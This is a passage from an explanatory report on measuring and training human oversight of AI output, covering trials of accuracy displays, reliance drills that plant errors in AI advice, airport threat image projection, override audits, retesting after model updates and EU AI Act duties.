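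One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each case. Each rating shown was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% range 1.4 to 13.9).

The result is encouraging, but the lights may have helped simply by pointing out the errors, and physicians could do better by following them without gaining any new skill. They might then miss errors that the three models also miss, especially if they stop checking when they see a green light. An employer who wants to use such a display should test it with some wrong outputs that have green lights and some right ones that have red lights.

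Half of the cases in this trial contained errors, so general suspicion would also have raised scores. Separate results for flawed and unaltered cases would show whether the nudge made physicians more selective. Qazi and colleagues tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so it is unclear whether the benchmark figure added anything.

### Planting errors in live work

Operators may behave differently in a test than at work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, discusses an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build confidence, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced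 readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The gap also overstates the harm from wrong advice, because correct suggestions probably raised the higher figures. Few hospitals would use a product that was wrong in 30% of cases. An employer can find out how many errors staff normally catch only by measuring this during normal work.

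Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose deliberately making an AI perform worse to see whether users still follow it on problems they would solve better alone. Their procedure for these reliance drills has five steps:

1. Decide what kind of mistake to introduce. It should be serious enough to matter but not so obvious that everyone would notice.
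2. Assess the risk, and decide whether to run the drill in live work or in a training environment.
3. Run the drill, either by editing the AI's output or by instructing the model to mislead the user.
4. Check for harm, including harm to morale, and explain to users what happened.
5. Help those who missed the mistake, starting with a warning and moving to a course if the problem continues.

In their main example, doctors use an AI to draft replies to patients' emails. About one draft in a thousand contains a small but important medical error, and the system blocks the email if the doctor tries to send it. Doctors can suspend the drills when something is urgent. Hunter and colleagues consider live drills too dangerous in any form for nuclear command and control, and would allow drills there only in a training environment.

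At that rate, drills can measure a team's catch rate but not one person's. A doctor who handles 50 drafts a day would see one planted error every 20 working days and would need more than two years to see 28. Twenty such doctors would face about 60 drills in three months. If they caught 42 of them, the 95% range for the team's catch rate would be 57% to 80%.

Missing the planted error in a single drill also doesn't prove over-reliance. Under Hunter and colleagues' definition, users over-rely only if they would have done better alone, and a live drill can't show this because it doesn't record their answer before they see the AI's. The employer can reduce this problem by planting only the kinds of errors that the operator has already caught in a two-stage test. Someone who rejects every output would catch every planted error, so the employer also needs to audit how often the same people reject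 correct outputs.

Hunter and colleagues haven't shown that drills improve performance. They outline a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills followed by feedback. If the last group did worse overall than the group with AI alone, the drills would probably have made the students too suspicious of the AI.

### What airport screening can teach

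Airport security has long used a practice of this kind, called threat image projection. Software adds pictures of fictional weapons or explosives to X-ray images of passengers' real bags. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the software reveals that the threat was fictional and records the result. Missing a fictional threat does no harm because the item was never in the bag.

Employers can copy airports' practice of revealing planted images immediately. In an invoice drill, the system would show a real invoice with an altered recommendation, wait for the operator's decision, then reveal the alteration and correct it before any money moved. Airports have to track false alarms as well as detection rates, because a screener who stopped every bag would find every planted threat. They also need to add new images regularly, or screeners may learn to recognise particular images rather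 than the threats they show.

The comparison is limited because threat image projection changes the evidence the screener examines, whereas a reliance drill changes only the advice. A high score at finding fictional guns therefore doesn't show how a screener would respond if an AI wrongly cleared a bag.

### Risks and ethics of planted errors

Planted errors can hurt people who never agreed to take part, such as a patient who receives wrong information or a supplier who waits longer for payment. Live drills are acceptable only if the system can stop the error before it has any effect. If a decision is irreversible, or a delay would be dangerous, the drill belongs in a training environment.

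Drills may make staff feel that their employer is trying to trick them. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills could make people anxious, lead them to distrust good advice, or drive them to use AI tools their employer doesn't monitor. They compare drills to the fake scam emails companies send to test their employees. An employer can tell staff in advance that drills happen and why, without saying when. It should also agree with staff on who sees individual results, and keep isolated misses out of performance reviews.

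Drills can make a very accurate AI seem less reliable than it is. If the AI is wrong in 0.5% of cases and the employer plants an error in another 1%, operators see three times as many errors as the AI makes. After each drill, the employer should tell operators that the error was planted, and it should give them regular access to the AI's true accuracy.

### Why override rates mislead

Most systems can record how often staff override the AI, but this rate is not a substitute for testing. In the earlier example, the course on scepticism produced the most overrides (23.0%) and the lowest accuracy. The override rate also depends on the AI's accuracy. After the course on failure modes, operators override 19.2% of outputs from an AI that is right 80% of the time. If the AI's accuracy rose to 90% and the operators' own accuracy, RAIR and RSR stayed the same, the rate would fall to 15.3%, and a manager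 might wrongly conclude that staff had become complacent.

An audit can show whether operators override the right recommendations. Suppose operators override 150 of 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations in a month. Auditors who can't see the AI's answers or the operators' decisions work out the right answer for 50 of the overridden cases and 50 of the accepted ones. They find that the operators were right in 30 of the 50 overridden cases and that the AI was wrong in 4 of the 50 accepted ones.

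| | Overridden | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 90 | 68 | 158 |
| AI right | 60 | 782 | 842 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Staff therefore caught about 57% of the AI's errors (90 of 158) and rejected about 7% of its right outputs (60 of 842). These rates show how often staff miss the AI's errors, but they aren't RSR and RAIR, because nobody recorded the staff's first answers.

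The audit should cover more accepted cases than overridden ones. If it finds 4 errors in 50 accepted cases, the true error rate among accepted cases could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%, and the share of errors caught anywhere from 36% to 77%. Finding 16 errors in 200 would narrow the range for the share caught to between 46% and 68%. Both ranges for the share caught ignore the smaller uncertainty about the overridden cases. Reviewing only overrides, as many employers would be tempted to do, would leave every accepted error undiscovered.

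### Retesting after a model update

An update can introduce errors in cases that operators have learned to trust, so the employer should run the new version on the saved test cases and compare its answers with the old version's before staff start using it.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | No change needed | New failure: warn staff and test whether they catch it |
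| Old version wrong | Fixed: tell staff and test whether they now accept these outputs | Old failure: keep it in the course |

If an update taught the invoice AI to read every currency correctly but made it misread some dates, operators would keep checking currencies and might not check dates. A short retest on both kinds of invoice, mixed with some ordinary ones, would show whether the warning had worked. The employer would need to repeat the full 200-case test only if the new version's errors followed a very different pattern.

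Some suppliers change their models without announcing it. Running the same saved cases every week can reveal these changes if the set is large enough. If a new failure affects 2% of cases, a random set of 50 has more than a one-in-three chance of including none of them, while a set of 200 has about a 2% chance. Language models can vary from one run to the next, so a single changed answer is a reason to run the case again before alerting anyone.

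Employers also need to retest when the work changes. If a company starts buying from a new country, its AI will process invoices unlike those in the original test, even if the model is the same.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on training and human oversight, some of which were changed on 27 July 2026 by amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. In the Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system, and a provider is one that develops it or sells it under its own name. The term "operator" covers these organisations and others in the supply chain, but not individual staff. The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

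| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy among staff who work with AI | 2 February 2025, with the present wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
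| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The earlier date for Articles 14 and 26 applies to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The later date applies to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. In *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin calls the postponement for stand-alone high-risk systems the most consequential amendment.

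An amendment weakened Article 4, which used to require measures to ensure, as far as possible, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. The new version, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces from the official journal, adds that organisations don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. Before the amendment, Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* (2025) reported that national authorities would begin enforcing the article on 3 August 2026, and the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough.

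The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it. Awareness is a weak requirement, since the physicians in the first Lahore trial had studied how to evaluate AI output critically and still did worse when the advice was flawed.

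Article 26 requires more, because deployers must assign oversight to people who are actually competent. It doesn't prescribe a test or a minimum score. Results from a two-stage test, with a record of the training that followed, would be sensible evidence of competence, but they aren't proof of compliance under the Act.

Several other provisions help an employer build and maintain such a programme:

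- Under Article 13, the provider's instructions must state the system's expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. This gives the employer a starting list of failure modes.
- Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months, which would give auditors a supply of past cases.
- Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on one, can become its provider. The original provider must then usually tell it about "known limitations and failure modes".

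Article 26 also requires deployers to use high-risk systems according to the provider's instructions, so an employer should check that the instructions allow planted errors before adding them to such a system's live output. The Act allows national laws and collective agreements to protect workers further, and these may restrict how an employer monitors individual staff.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face from camera footage, Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. Exceptions apply in areas such as policing and border control. A second reviewer adds less protection if both reviewers have the same gap in their knowledge, as most pairs of invoice operators did with credit notes.

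These duties don't cover every system. The invoice AI would probably not count as high-risk, so only Article 4 would apply to its owner. High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For AI in products with their own safety rules, the Commission can limit Article 14 where those rules give equal or better protection. Articles 14 and 26 don't apply directly to some of these products, including cars and aircraft.
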